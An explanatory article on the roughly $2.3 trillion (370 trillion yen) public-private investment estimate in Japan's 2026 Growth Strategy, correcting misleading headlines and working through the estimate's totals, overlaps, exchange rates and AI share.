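# The $2.3 trillion figure behind Japan's 2026 AI and robot plan: what it counts, how much is for AI, and who pays

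## What ZeroHedge reported and which programme it meant

The Japan Growth Strategy is an industrial plan that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government adopted in July 2026. It covers 17 fields, including semiconductors, shipbuilding, drug development, fusion energy and video games. The government estimates that companies and the state will invest more than 370 trillion yen in these fields by fiscal 2040, or about $2.3 trillion at the June 2026 exchange rate. ZeroHedge, a US financial news and commentary website, put that sum in the headline of a July 2026 article about a Japanese AI model and 10 million AI robots. The model and the robots are part of the strategy, but most of the $2.3 trillion is for other things. Companies would provide a large part of the money, and no budget contains the full sum.

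Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025 and campaigned in the lower-house election of February 2026 for a fiscal policy that she calls "responsible and proactive". "Proactive" means more state spending on investment, planned over several years at a time. Takaichi explained her reasoning at a meeting on 24 June 2026, whose minutes Japan's Cabinet Office published as *経済財政諮問会議（令和８年第８回）・日本成長戦略会議（第５回）議事要旨* (2026). She argued that Japan has the technology and the efficient workers and lacks only domestic investment, because austerity and a reliance on one-off supplementary budgets gave companies no basis for planning. In her view, state investment would encourage companies to invest too, capacity, jobs and incomes would grow, and tax revenue would then rise without higher tax rates.

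The responsible half is a promise to lower the debt-to-GDP ratio (government debt divided by the economy's yearly output) steadily over several years. Earlier governments aimed for a primary surplus, meaning revenue above spending before debt-servicing costs, but repeatedly postponed it, according to Japan Today's *Japan OKs economic policy blueprint focused on aggressive spending shift* (2026). Japan's debt is more than twice the size of its economy, so investors watch such changes closely. They sold Japanese bonds and the yen after learning that a draft of the July policy guidelines omitted the phrase "fiscal consolidation".

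Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March and is named after the year in which it begins. Fiscal 2026 began in April 2026, and fiscal 2040 ends in March 2041. English reports that give the date as "by 2040" therefore leave out the last three months.

### The headline and the article under it

ZeroHedge presented the model and the robots as the next step in a "$2.3 trillion plan". The article's web address contains a different sum, $6.1 billion. Publishing software often builds the address from the first headline and keeps it when an editor changes the headline, so the first headline probably gave the smaller sum. The $6.1 billion is the dollar value of 1 trillion yen, the most the government may pay over five years towards the model, which a consortium of companies named Noetra is developing.

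In the body of its article, ZeroHedge correctly described the $2.3 trillion as combined public and private investment and the 1 trillion yen as a ceiling. Only the headline is misleading, because it gives the impression that the Japanese government has committed $2.3 trillion to an AI model and a fleet of robots. The government has not committed that money and would pay only part of it, and the sum is not an estimate of what a model and robots would cost. The larger amount is 370 times the smaller one, and even the smaller one depends on results.

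*Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026), in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, put state support for the model at up to $6.1 billion over five years, depending on results. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, however, did what ZeroHedge did: 李's *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来* had a headline about a home-grown model, ten million robots and a $2.3 trillion bet on the future, but its text correctly assigned the $2.3 trillion to a national strategy for 17 fields and described the 1 trillion yen as an upper limit subject to yearly review.

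The $2.3 trillion investment estimate for the entire strategy is also easy to confuse with this year's commission for the model, which is worth about $2.3 billion. The industry ministry has commissioned that project from Noetra and a public research institute, AIST, for 380 billion yen in the current fiscal year, and eWeek's *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* converted the amount to dollars. A story about Japanese robots can therefore correctly include both figures.

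The link between the robots and the large total is real enough to make "next step" a fair description. At the June meeting, Takaichi used physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the material world, as the leading example of what the strategy would do. The plan for physical AI is to build a domestic multimodal model, one that handles images and other data as well as text, and to make it the common base for robots in factories, logistics and nursing care. Japan's Cabinet Office also explicitly tied its physical AI roadmap to the government's AI robotics strategy, which contains the figure of 10 million robots.

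李 went further and called the model and the robots the core of the 370 trillion yen strategy. That is not an accurate description of the money, because Japan Today reported that the investment is mainly focused on semiconductors, and physical AI is one of 62 products and technologies on the government's list. The claim has some basis in the government's language. The Cabinet Office's July outline of the strategy, *日本成長戦略（案）概要* (2026), makes an advantage in physical AI central to upgrading every industry.

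### From the first reports to the cabinet

The estimate became public about a month before the cabinet adopted it. The aggregator page Jp¥online's *Japan Growth Strategy Eyes 370 Trillion Yen in 17 Sectors by 2040* (2026) traces it to an item by the public broadcaster NHK late on 18 June. The business daily Nikkei reported it on Friday 19 June, without naming a source. Makiko Yamazaki of Reuters covered Nikkei's report in English the next day, already giving the figure in dollars as "about $2.3 trillion in combined public and private investment by 2040". The Prime Minister's Office did not answer a call from Reuters that day.

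The government published the estimate on Wednesday 24 June, at a joint meeting of two advisory councils that Takaichi heads, the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy and one for the growth strategy. The estimate appears in a two-page paper from Japan's Cabinet Office, *戦略17分野の「主要な製品・技術等」における官民投資額* (roughly, "public and private investment in the main products and technologies of the 17 strategic fields"). The paper lists an amount for almost every item and gives a total of more than 370 trillion yen. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for the growth strategy, told the meeting that the total was given as "more than" 370 trillion because the ministries had not yet worked out figures up to fiscal 2040 for some products. The ministries based the total largely on hearings with leading companies and industry bodies.

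The figure began to lose its qualifications that same day, partly because of the government. The Cabinet Office had written that it *assumed* investment on this scale "at present". A one-page public summary from Japan's Prime Minister's Office, *「日本列島を、強く豊かに。」*, gives only "more than 370 trillion yen of public-private investment by 2040". Bloomberg's first report, by Yokoyama and Nohara, was headlined *Japan unveils US$2.3 tril investment plan for next 14 years*. Two days later, The Star in Malaysia ran a longer Bloomberg article as *Takaichi unveils US$2.3 trillion spending plan* (2026). Unlike "investment", which can come from anyone, "spending plan" next to a prime minister's name sounds like public money, although the article describes a combination of public and private investment. ZeroHedge's headline came last and was the first of these to pair the figure with the model and the robots.

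The robot plan was probably paired with the 370 trillion yen figure because both appeared in government documents released on the same day. On 30 June the government issued its revised robot strategy, with the target of 10 million AI robots in 18 sectors by 2040. That day the draft Japan Growth Strategy also went to the growth council, and the draft Basic Policy on Economic and Fiscal Management and Reform, the yearly guidelines from which the government prepares its budget, went to the economic council. Toshihiro Nagahama, an economist on the economic council, reported in a Japanese commentary, 永濱 (2026), *経済財政諮問会議（2026 年 6 月 30 日）解説*, that the draft guidelines already contained the 370 trillion yen.

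ZeroHedge published its article after this, but before the cabinet had adopted anything. The 370 trillion yen was then an estimate in draft documents, and the government was still settling the strategy's text with the ruling parties. The process ended on Tuesday 21 July, when the two councils met jointly again and the cabinet approved the strategy and the Basic Policy.

*戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案） 参考資料*, the Cabinet Office's reference paper for the July meeting, repeated the June total and its description. Adoption gave the figure firmer political standing but did not attach money to it. A month later, Jiji Press' *FOCUS* (2026) reported that the government had still not made clear the funding sources or the size of the budget category it was creating for the strategy.

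### An estimate, a target and a budget

Much of the confusion arises because news reports use "estimate", "target" and "budget" almost interchangeably. An estimate is a judgement of what will happen under certain conditions. A target is a result somebody has undertaken to aim for. A budget is an amount a government may spend in a given year, once parliament has passed it. A sum can move from one category to the next, but appearing in a headline doesn't change its category.

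The 370 trillion yen is an estimate. The Cabinet Office calls it 想定, "assumed" or "expected", and its officials wrote that they would keep refining the figure, including during the budget process. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 370 T. Yen in Strategic Investments by FY 2040* was closest to this, reporting that the government "projected" the sum. Yamazaki, following Nikkei, called it a target, as did Japan Today after the cabinet's approval. Yokoyama and Nohara wrote that the plan "calls for" the investment, with part of it "earmarked" for AI and chips. "Earmarked" is the least accurate of these words because it normally describes money that somebody already has.

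"Target" is looser than the official term, but it has some basis, since Takaichi called the content of the roadmaps very ambitious and the government has designed policies to bring the investment about. However, the government has a separate investment target. On consecutive lines, the July outline lists 250 trillion yen of private capital investment within Japan in fiscal 2040 as a joint target of government and business, and the 370 trillion yen as what the government expects in the 62 products and technologies.

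The two sums also measure different things. The 250 trillion yen is a target for a single year's domestic investment by private companies in all industries. The 370 trillion yen is an estimated total over many years for selected products, including the state's share. Only the yearly target changed between the June and July papers. In June the officials contrasted their estimate with a target of 200 trillion yen, which dated from January 2025. The business federation Keidanren then proposed 250 trillion yen, as Kiuchi recounted in the July minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, and the July paper gives that higher target in the same footnote.

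Kazuto Suzuki, a University of Tokyo professor and member of the growth council, welcomed the figure at the June meeting but warned that it must not take on a life of its own and be misread. He saw the investment as a means of renewing industry around AI and making Japan less dependent on other countries and harder for them to do without.

The first budget that could fund the strategy is the one for fiscal 2027, which begins in April 2027. Takaichi told the June meeting that the spending needed for the roadmaps would take shape towards the end of the year. The government's science agency, JST, described the fiscal 2027 budget in *Toward a "Strong and Prosperous Japan"* (2026) as the first that the Takaichi cabinet has built from the opening guidelines onwards. It is also the first with a new category for the strategy's investments, in which ministries may request money without an upper limit.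 As of 6 December 2026, the cabinet had not yet settled the budget.

Another figure in circulation, 10 trillion yen a year of state spending, is an assumption in a government simulation, not a budget figure. Japan's Cabinet Office released the simulation, *日本成長戦略の下での中長期的な経済・財政の姿に関する試算* (2026), on the same evening as the estimate. The officials wrote that they could not yet specify the extra spending, so they had put in 10 trillion yen "mechanically" for every year. Takaichi stressed that this was a calculation and not a limit on the budget.

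| Sum | What it covers | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| More than 370 trillion yen, total to fiscal 2040 | State and company investment in 62 products and technologies | Estimate |
| 250 trillion yen, in fiscal 2040 alone | Investment within Japan by all private companies | Target |
| 10 trillion yen a year from fiscal 2027, adjusted for inflation | Extra state spending | Assumption in a simulation |
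| Up to 1 trillion yen over five years | State support for the AI model | Ceiling, depending on results |
| 380 billion yen, in fiscal 2026 | This year's project with Noetra and AIST | Commission |

Only the last row is money that the state has assigned to somebody, and it is about a thousandth of the first.

### From yen to dollars

The $2.3 trillion figure is 370 trillion yen converted at 161.28 yen to the dollar, the rate Yamazaki gave, which comes to $2.294 trillion before rounding. The government's estimate is in yen, so its dollar value changes daily with the exchange rate.

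Because the dollar figure is rounded, 370 trillion yen comes to $2.3 trillion at any rate between about 157.5 and 164.4 yen to the dollar. The $6.1 billion for the AI model implies a slightly weaker yen, at roughly 164 to the dollar, which is near the top of that range. The same 370 trillion yen is $2.5 trillion at 150 yen to the dollar, $2.4 trillion at 155 and $2.2 trillion at 170. Dividing 370 by the exchange rate on any day gives the value in trillions of dollars. If a later article gives $2.2 or $2.5 trillion, it makes sense to check the exchange rate before considering whether the government has revised its estimate.

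The Edge Singapore, which carried the report by Yokoyama and Nohara, printed the total in Singapore dollars, as "$3 trillion", alongside the US dollar amount.

All of these dollar figures are conversions at one day's exchange rate. Companies and ministries would spend the money until 2041, mostly in yen and mostly inside Japan. The conversions help foreign readers judge the size of the programme, but they are not a forecast of its cost in dollars.

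### Fourteen years or fifteen

Reports also differ on the length of the period. Yokoyama and Nohara wrote of "the 14-year period ending in March 2041", and Wallstreetcn used 14 years in a headline on 25 June. In its June paper, the government described the total as the sum of yearly investment over the 15 years to fiscal 2040, and it kept that wording in July. Those 15 years begin with fiscal 2026, which was already under way when the June paper came out.

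Bloomberg's reporters did not explain their 14-year count, but it may reflect the start date used in the simulation published that evening. The simulation adds the extra state spending from fiscal 2027 onwards, and there are 14 fiscal years from then through fiscal 2040, running from April 2027 to March 2041. The reporters may equally have subtracted 2026 from 2040, or dropped the odd months from the 14 years and nine months remaining until March 2041. The investment total is for 15 years, not 14.

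Two members of the councils independently confirm this. In an English commentary, *Commentary on the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy (June 24, 2026)*, Nagahama (2026) gave the period as "the 15-year period leading up to FY2040". Takuji Aida, chief economist at the Tokyo branch of Crédit Agricole Securities and a member of the growth council, cited about 25 trillion yen a year for the strategic fields at the June meeting. Spread over 15 years, 370 trillion yen is 24.7 trillion a year, which is close to Aida's number. Over 14 years, it is 26.4 trillion.

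The difference has little effect on the overall scale, but it matters more when calculating the state's share. At 10 trillion yen a year, that share comes to 140 trillion yen over the simulation's 14 years or 150 trillion yen over the estimate's 15 years. Neither total is an official figure. Combined investment by the state and companies averages about $153 billion a year over 15 years at the June exchange rate.

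## Checking how the 370 trillion yen total was calculated

Ministries estimated investment for each of the 62 products and technologies, and officials added the estimates and subtracted overlaps. The amounts in the published table come to about 420 trillion yen, not 370 trillion. Two items that appear twice account for about half of the difference, and the officials did not explain the rest. The total leaves out later years for some items and includes both new investment and spending already under way.

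### From company plans to a national total

In November 2025 Takaichi told ministers to write investment roadmaps stating what companies and the state would invest in, when, and how much they aimed to invest. An April 2026 Cabinet Secretariat briefing paper quotes the instruction. The Cabinet Secretariat's draft roadmaps from that spring for items outside a first batch still lacked the investment details, which officials promised to add by summer.

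Each of the 17 fields had a working group of academics, think-tank researchers and company representatives. Takaichi told the June meeting that the groups had met 54 times with a combined 186 participants, according to minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office. In one field, officials had interviewed almost 100 people from private companies.

Officials described the method in the June paper from Japan's Cabinet Office. The working groups first looked for a way Japanese companies could win business in each product or technology, and for the obstacles to investment. Officials then turned this into a roadmap with policies such as investment support, government purchasing and international cooperation. For example, the target in the roadmap for undersea cables is to raise Japanese companies' share of newly laid cable worldwide from 20% to about 35% by 2030. It lists investments totaling 2.4 trillion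 yen, including factories, cable-laying ships and research.

Next, the responsible ministry asked leading companies and industry bodies what they planned or expected to invest if the roadmap went ahead, and added up the answers. For fields with many other companies, and for the late 2030s, for which few companies have firm plans, officials extended the figures using growth rates and trends in the market or in investment.

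To estimate the state's part, officials assumed how quickly each product would move from research through demonstration and full commercial sale to mass production. They applied what they called mechanical assumptions about the state's involvement at each stage. The paper does not give those assumptions, and its table does not separate public from private money.

In the draft strategy of 30 June, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that the 370 trillion yen total assumes steady implementation of the support measures in the roadmaps. Companies had not committed to investing the amounts they reported to the ministries, and some may have given high figures in the hope of attracting support.

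The total also depends heavily on the growth rates used over the 15 years. Investment that starts at 1 trillion yen a year adds up to 21.6 trillion yen if it grows by 5% annually and 27.2 trillion, about a quarter more, if it grows by 8%. The officials did not publish the rates they used, so nobody can test how much of the total depends on them.

Goushi Kataoka, an economist at PwC Consulting and a member of the growth council, wrote in a memo for the June meeting, published by Japan's Cabinet Office, that the total leans towards fields whose market size is easy to foresee, such as chips, medicines and games. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), in *骨太方針のポイント①*, likewise attributed about half of the total to AI and digital technology. Kataoka thought that defence, aerospace, shipbuilding and materials might have more room to grow than the figures suggest, because the state can create demand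 there. He regarded 370 trillion yen as the minimum the economy needs.

### Adding up the table

The table has 64 lines for 62 items, because biopharmaceuticals and green steel each appear under two fields. The subtotals below are sums of the published lines.

| Field | Lines | Trillion yen | Gaps and repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and semiconductors | 3 | 101.6 | |
| Digital and cybersecurity | 6 | 55.4 | Four lines stop at fiscal 2035 |
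| Information and communications | 3 | 28.8 | |
| Quantum technology | 3 | 13.2 | |
| Defence | 3 | 4.7 | Naval ships have one year's figure, not added here |
| Aviation and space | 6 | 18.5 | |
| Ocean technology | 3 | 3.3 | |
| Shipbuilding | 3 | 1.1 | One line stops at 2034, one at 2035; LNG carriers have no figure |
| Materials | 6 | 16.9 | Includes some overseas mining and smelting |
| Synthetic biology | 2 | 33.6 | Includes biopharmaceuticals, 20.8 |
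| Drugs and advanced medicine | 5 | 64.1 | Repeats biopharmaceuticals, 20.8 |
| Energy security and decarbonisation | 7 | 28.8 | Repeats green steel, 4.2, from materials |
| Fusion energy | 1 | 3.1 | Assumes a single demonstration plant |
| Disaster prevention | 1 | 2.6 | Stops at fiscal 2030 |
| Port logistics | 3 | 1.2 | |
| Food technology | 4 | 9.7 | |
| Games, anime and other content | 5 | 33.7 | All lines stop at fiscal 2033 |
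| **All lines** | **64** | **420.3** | |
| **Without the two repeats** | **62** | **395.3** | |

Ministers' figures match these sums where they overlap. The minister for ocean policy gave 3.3 trillion yen for that field in June, and Takaichi gave 78.5 trillion for physical AI and its semiconductors, which is the total of those two lines. The amounts did not change between June and July. Adding the single-year figure for naval ships, about 340 billion yen, would raise the total only to 395.6 trillion.

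### The unexplained 25 trillion yen

Counting biopharmaceuticals and green steel only once removes 25 trillion yen, but the sum is still about 25 trillion yen above the official total. Rounding in the individual lines is far too small to explain this. The officials wrote that they had excluded overlaps between items, so the rest of the gap should be investment that belongs to more than one item. Neither the June paper nor the July version lists these overlaps. 永濱 (2026), in *経済財政諮問会議（2026 年 6 月 24 日）解説*, also describes the total as free of overlaps but doesn't list them.

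The July roadmaps from Japan's Cabinet Office do show where overlaps could arise:

- The dual-use item, worth 4.3 trillion yen, covers technology with both civilian and military uses. It explicitly includes aerospace, chips, materials and medicine, which have their own lines.
- Small drones appear under defence and again under aviation. Both roadmaps aim for a supply of 80,000 aircraft and key parts by 2030.
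- The aviation roadmaps for drones and flying cars both include a wind tunnel at JAXA, Japan's space agency.
- The self-driving item, worth 8.2 trillion yen, includes base stations and networks. The wireless roadmap also supports networks for self-driving vehicles.
- The item for government computer systems, worth 7.4 trillion yen, includes data centres and cloud services. The cloud and data-centre item includes public-sector purchases of digital technology.

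These cases alone cannot explain the whole gap. Even if other lines already included the full amounts of the dual-use, self-driving, government-systems, flying-car and smaller drone items, the overlap would total only 20.6 trillion yen, and a complete overlap is very unlikely.

There may be a larger overlap in medicine. One line, worth 23.4 trillion yen, covers drugs and regenerative medicine products that are the first or best of their kind. The biopharmaceuticals line, worth 20.8 trillion yen, also covers regenerative medicine products. A new biological drug could fit both lines. The table does not show whether officials deducted any such overlap.

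Another possible explanation is that officials mistakenly subtracted the repeated items, biopharmaceuticals and green steel, twice. Deleting both appearances of each, instead of only the second, removes 50 trillion yen and leaves 370.3 trillion, which closely matches "more than 370 trillion". If officials did this, the correct total would be 395 trillion yen less any real overlaps. The match may also be a coincidence, since real overlaps do exist. The published papers do not include the calculation needed to tell.

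Some overlaps had already been removed before officials drew up the table. The roadmaps for physical AI and vertical AI (AI built for one industry or kind of work) assign their data centres to the cloud item. Subtracting those data centres when checking the total would therefore remove them twice.

### Missing years and missing items

The "more than" in front of 370 trillion yen allows for several gaps in the total. Twelve lines, together worth 79.4 trillion yen, or a fifth of the 395.3 trillion, end before fiscal 2040. For example, the cloud and data-centre line stops at fiscal 2035, and the games line stops at fiscal 2033. The officials added nothing for the later years.

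If all 12 lines began in fiscal 2026 and continued to fiscal 2040 at their average yearly pace, they would add about 56 trillion yen. This is a rough calculation, not a forecast, because investment in data centres or games could rise or fall sharply by then. The amount is more than twice the unexplained overlap and would change the total in the opposite direction.

The differing end dates also distort comparisons between products. The totals for games and new drugs are similar, at 24.5 trillion and 23.4 trillion yen. If the games figure starts in fiscal 2026, it covers eight years and averages about 3.1 trillion yen a year. That is about twice the yearly average for new drugs, which is about 1.6 trillion yen over 15 years.

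The table also cannot show how total investment would change over time. If spending is spread evenly within each line, the 395.3 trillion yen comes to about 30 trillion a year until fiscal 2030 and 21 trillion a year after fiscal 2035. This fall appears only because some lines end early.

The table's figures for defence and shipbuilding are incomplete. For naval ships, it gives only the roughly 340 billion yen in the fiscal 2026 budget, which would total 5.1 trillion yen if repeated for 15 years. Officials expected to add more after the government revised its defence strategy. The table gives no figure for liquefied natural gas (LNG) tankers, which the government added as the 62nd item only in June. Officials were still discussing the amount in July.

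Officials expected further investment in disaster prevention from a separate national resilience plan worth just over 20 trillion yen up to fiscal 2030, but did not say how much of that plan belonged in the strategy. They also expected fusion investment to rise above 3.1 trillion yen if industry gained confidence after the first power-generation trials in the 2030s.

Officials said they would add the investment for any new products that joined the list, so the total can grow without any company deciding to invest more. If a later government paper gives a figure well above 370 trillion yen, readers would need to check the number of items on the list and their end dates before concluding that investment plans have expanded.

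Some of the money would leave Japan. One materials item, worth 6.3 trillion yen, includes overseas mines and smelters, and the table does not list their cost separately. The June paper therefore described the total as "mainly" domestic investment. The draft strategy, six days later, omitted "mainly".

### Investment that would have happened anyway

Even a complete and correctly added total would not measure the strategy's effect, because neither the June table nor the July table includes an estimate of what companies and the state would have invested without the strategy. Ministries asked companies for their planned and expected investment, so the answers could include factories that companies had already approved as well as ones they would build only with a subsidy.

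The space roadmaps list continuing investments separately from new ones, but each gives only one amount for both. The satellite roadmap gives 6.4 trillion yen for "continuing" investments, such as completing a seven-satellite navigation system, and "new" ones, such as ground stations for services that companies could sell worldwide. The rocket roadmap gives 2.3 trillion yen for continued technology development and for new factories and launch sites.

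The wireless item shows how much of the total could be existing investment. It comes to 20.5 trillion yen over 15 years, an average of 1.37 trillion a year. Japan's mobile operators alone invested 1.38 trillion yen in their mobile businesses in 2024, down from 1.64 trillion in 2021, according to the same roadmap. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the wireless item also covers satellite links, research and equipment makers. Even so, wireless investment would not have to rise above its present level to match the estimate.

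Much of the 10.3 trillion yen estimated for quantum computing, by contrast, would probably have to be new investment. The estimate averages about 690 billion yen a year, while the state has recently invested about 100 billion a year and private investment has not been growing.

The mix of products also suggests that the total includes a good deal of ordinary business investment. In July, Japan's Cabinet Office classed 37 of the 62 items as already in commercial use or mass production, 20 as being demonstrated and five as still in research. Companies that already sell games, medicines or chips have to invest to stay in business, with or without a national strategy. Government support might still make them invest more, sooner, or in Japan instead of abroad.

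Whether the money is new affects the economic argument for the strategy. Takuji Aida, the council member from Crédit Agricole, told the June meeting that Japan was about 30 trillion yen a year short of the public and private investment it needed. He counted the strategy's roughly 25 trillion a year towards closing that gap, along with later additions and other investment the government hopes to stimulate. The calculation works only if the 25 trillion is additional to existing investment. The government's separate simulation, which produced a figure of 410 trillion yen for private investment, does not divide the 370 trillion into new and existing plans either.

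### The yearly average and the yearly target

The strategy's total averages 24.7 trillion yen a year, about an eighth of the government's old target for private investment in fiscal 2040 (200 trillion yen) and a tenth of the new one (250 trillion). These fractions give a sense of scale, but they are not the strategic fields' share of private investment, because the 24.7 trillion includes state money and is an average over the whole period, while the targets are for its last year. Comparing 370 trillion directly with 250 trillion is more misleading, because it sets a 15-year total against a single year and makes the selected products look larger than all private investment. If private companies invested only half of the new target every year, they would invest 1,875 trillion yen in 15 years, about five times the strategy's total.

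In the July paper, officials also estimated each item's "economic ripple effect", a figure that is easy to mistake for investment. It includes extra production at suppliers and the later effects of higher household income and business investment. For semiconductors, they estimated investment of 68 trillion yen and a ripple effect of 443.3 trillion yen, which is more than the investment total for the whole strategy. Officials warned that the ripple effects of different items overlap and should not be added together.

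Kazuto Suzuki, who warned the council that the 370 trillion yen figure should not be repeated without its context, did not object to its size. In a memo published by Japan's Cabinet Office, he wrote that it was unsurprising for 62 products and technologies to add up to so much investment over 15 years. He worried that the media would notice only the total. He wrote that adding up numbers is not a strategy, and asked the government to state how each product would make Japan less dependent on other countries, or other countries more dependent on Japan.

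## Working out how much of the total goes to AI

AI accounts for between about 3% and 39% of the 370 trillion yen, depending on which products count as AI. The item for physical AI, which includes the domestic model and the robots in ZeroHedge's headline, is 10.5 trillion yen. The official field called "AI and semiconductors" is 101.6 trillion yen, but two-thirds of that is for chips, some of which go into cars and other ordinary products. The AI total passes 140 trillion yen only if it also includes data centres, batteries and self-driving vehicles.

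| What counts as AI | Trillion yen | Share of 370 trillion | US dollars | Reason for this definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical AI | 10.5 | 3% | $65 billion | Includes the model and the robots |
| Physical and vertical AI | 33.6 | 9% | $208 billion | AI itself, without chips and data centres |
| Physical AI and chips | 78.5 | 21% | $487 billion | Takaichi's example: robots and the chips they need |
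| AI and semiconductors | 101.6 | 27% | $630 billion | The official field |
| The official field plus cloud, data centres and batteries | 134.3 | 36% | $833 billion | Adds the computers that AI runs on |
| All of these plus self-driving | 142.5 | 39% | $884 billion | Adds AI that drives vehicles |

The yen amounts come from the Japanese Cabinet Office's June table, and the dollar amounts use the June exchange rate. The shares are approximate because the 370 trillion yen total excludes unpublished overlaps that the individual lines still include. As a share of the sum of the lines, 395 trillion yen, the broadest definition falls from 39% to 36%, the official field falls from 27% to 26%, and physical AI stays at about 3%.

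Adding lines together may also count some investment twice. For example, batteries appear in the plans for both robots and data centres, and sensors in the plans for both robots and chips.

For a news story about a Japanese AI model and robots, 10.5 trillion yen is the right figure to compare with the total. The figure for the official field is more useful for describing Japan's AI industry and its suppliers, as long as the description mentions chips.

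### Physical AI and vertical AI

The July roadmaps from Japan's Cabinet Office describe what each sum would pay for. The 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI covers research and factories for AI robots and their motors, gears, sensors and batteries. It includes developing AI models to control the robots, the cost to companies of installing the robots, and state purchases for disaster response, construction and defence. Officials did not divide the sum between software and hardware. The state may pay up to 1 trillion yen towards the domestic model, which is less than a tenth of the physical AI sum.

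Japan aims to win more than 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040, or 20 trillion yen out of about 60 trillion. Japanese companies now have about 70% of the industrial robot market, worth around 0.8 trillion yen, and just over 10% of the service robot market, worth around 2.8 trillion. Their sales total about 0.9 trillion yen, roughly a quarter of the two markets combined. To reach the target, they would have to raise their share only moderately but increase their sales more than twentyfold. The comparison is loose because future AI robots are not the same product as today's robots, but it shows how heavily the target depends on the forecast of a 60 trillion yen market.

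Vertical AI accounts for 23.1 trillion yen. It combines data, a model and an application in one system for a particular industry or kind of work. The roadmap has 19 priority areas, including manufacturing, finance, drug discovery, nursing care, farming, policing and defence. The money would pay for companies and public bodies to adopt these systems, for developers to build them, and for safety testing. Development includes building AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and adapting models that other developers have released openly. The sum also covers new businesses and the reorganisation of industries, so part of it may go to things few people would call AI.

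The government wants Japanese companies to win at least 5 trillion yen of sales in 2030, in a world market of 33 trillion. Officials expect the Japanese market to grow from about 1 trillion yen in 2024 to about 3 trillion in 2030. Even if Japanese companies won that entire market, they would still need at least 2 trillion yen of sales abroad to reach the target.

These two items can reasonably be counted together as AI, because Japan's Cabinet Office named vertical and physical AI as the two areas it would concentrate on in a July presentation on AI policy. Their combined 33.6 trillion yen is the best figure for AI as distinct from the industries that supply it, but it leaves out the data centres for both kinds of AI, which officials counted elsewhere.

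### Chips

The chip item is officially titled "semiconductors at the core of physical intelligent systems". These systems are machines that combine AI with sensors and motors. The 68 trillion yen covers much more than the robot chips the title suggests. It would pay for research and factories for the chips and electronic components that data centres, robots and existing industries such as carmaking need. These include logic chips for calculation, memory chips, sensors, and microcontrollers, which are small chips that control machines. The money would also pay for design centres, training and infrastructure for the factories.

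Officials did not separate chips for AI from other chips in the 68 trillion yen figure. Some of it should count as AI, because AI models need advanced chips and the government expects AI services to create much of the demand for them, but counting all of it would overstate AI's share.

内閣府・経済産業省's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), a briefing paper for the working group on AI and chips, gives the argument for treating the two as one field. Officials from the Cabinet Office and the industry ministry wrote that competition in AI was moving away from training ever larger models on data from the web. They expected the advantage to go to countries that could combine AI with data from factories, hospitals and other workplaces and put it into machines. Japan has experience in controlling machines and in making the older types of chip that this requires. If the officials are right, investment in sensors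 and microcontrollers is part of AI policy even though these chips do not run large models.

The government aims for sales of chips made in Japan to reach 15 trillion yen in 2030 and 40 trillion in 2040. The target covers chips from any factory in Japan, whoever owns it, so it would include those made by the Taiwanese company TSMC in Kumamoto and by the Japanese company Rapidus in Hokkaido.

Officials expect the world chip market to exceed 140 trillion yen by 2030, so sales of 15 trillion yen would be at most about 11% of it. Japan's chip industry once had about half of the world market and now has less than 10%, so the 2030 target would do little more than maintain Japan's share of a growing market. Officials gave no forecast of the world market in 2040, so there is no comparable way to work out what share 40 trillion yen would be.

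Chips would receive about twice as much investment as physical and vertical AI combined. Miku Hirano, chief executive of the AI company Cinnamon and a member of the growth council, wanted more emphasis on putting AI to use. In the June minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, she argued that investing in AI does not raise productivity until workplaces adopt it. She expected vertical AI to have an effect within a few years, and chips and physical AI to take longer because they require building physical things. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and also a council member, agreed that physical AI still needs a lot of research. But chip factories are expensive, so the larger sum does not necessarily mean the government considers chips more important than the use of AI.

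### Data centres and batteries

The item for cloud services, data centres and batteries is 32.7 trillion yen up to fiscal 2035. It counts as AI under a broad definition because it includes the data centres for physical and vertical AI. But it also includes ordinary cloud computing, government purchases of digital technology, training, and research into faster and more efficient connections inside data centres.

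The published papers do not show how much of the 32.7 trillion yen is for batteries. Officials added batteries to the item after the Cabinet Secretariat's April draft, which listed it only as "cloud and data centres". That draft had no investment figure, so we cannot work out the amount for batteries by subtracting an earlier total from the later one.

Many of the batteries have little to do with AI. In a June paper, Japan's industry ministry described their use in electric cars, grid balancing, and backup power for data centres and mobile base stations (経済産業省, 2026). The ministry has been expanding battery production since 2022, well before the growth strategy. Its goal is to have enough factories by 2030 to make 150 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, and it expected state-supported projects to bring capacity above 100 gigawatt-hours (経済産業省, 2026). The July roadmap covers car and grid batteries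 as well as those for AI data centres, which need batteries that can release a lot of power quickly.

The Cabinet Office's AI presentation forecasts that AI-related investment, such as data centres, will triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. If it kept growing at that rate, it would total about 20 trillion yen from 2026 to 2035, leaving more than 12 trillion of the 32.7 trillion yen item for batteries, ordinary cloud services and everything else. This estimate is uncertain because the forecast may define AI-related investment differently, and the strategy is supposed to raise investment above what would otherwise happen. Even so, it is a reason not to treat the full 32.7 trillion yen as spending on AI data centres.

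The government wants the domestic cloud market to grow from about 4 trillion yen to 30 trillion by 2035. That requires growth of about 22% a year for ten years, close to the current rate of just over 20%. The government also wants Japanese companies to triple their battery sales by 2035, while officials expect the world market only to double.

The early end date makes the item look smaller relative to chips than it is. If it starts in fiscal 2026, it averages 3.3 trillion yen a year, compared with 4.5 trillion for chips. If it continued at that pace to fiscal 2040, it would reach 49 trillion yen, and the total for AI under the broadest definition would reach about 159 trillion. AI's share would hardly change, because the other items that end early would also grow if they were extended.

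### Self-driving vehicles

Self-driving technology is in the digital field, with 8.2 trillion yen, but there is a good case for counting it as AI. The physical AI roadmap lists self-driving cars, drones and factory machines as markets Japan should try to win. Some of the investment is plainly for AI, including the computing power to develop "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from recognising the surroundings to choosing a path. The rest includes vehicle production lines, and the mobile base stations and networks used to monitor the vehicles remotely.

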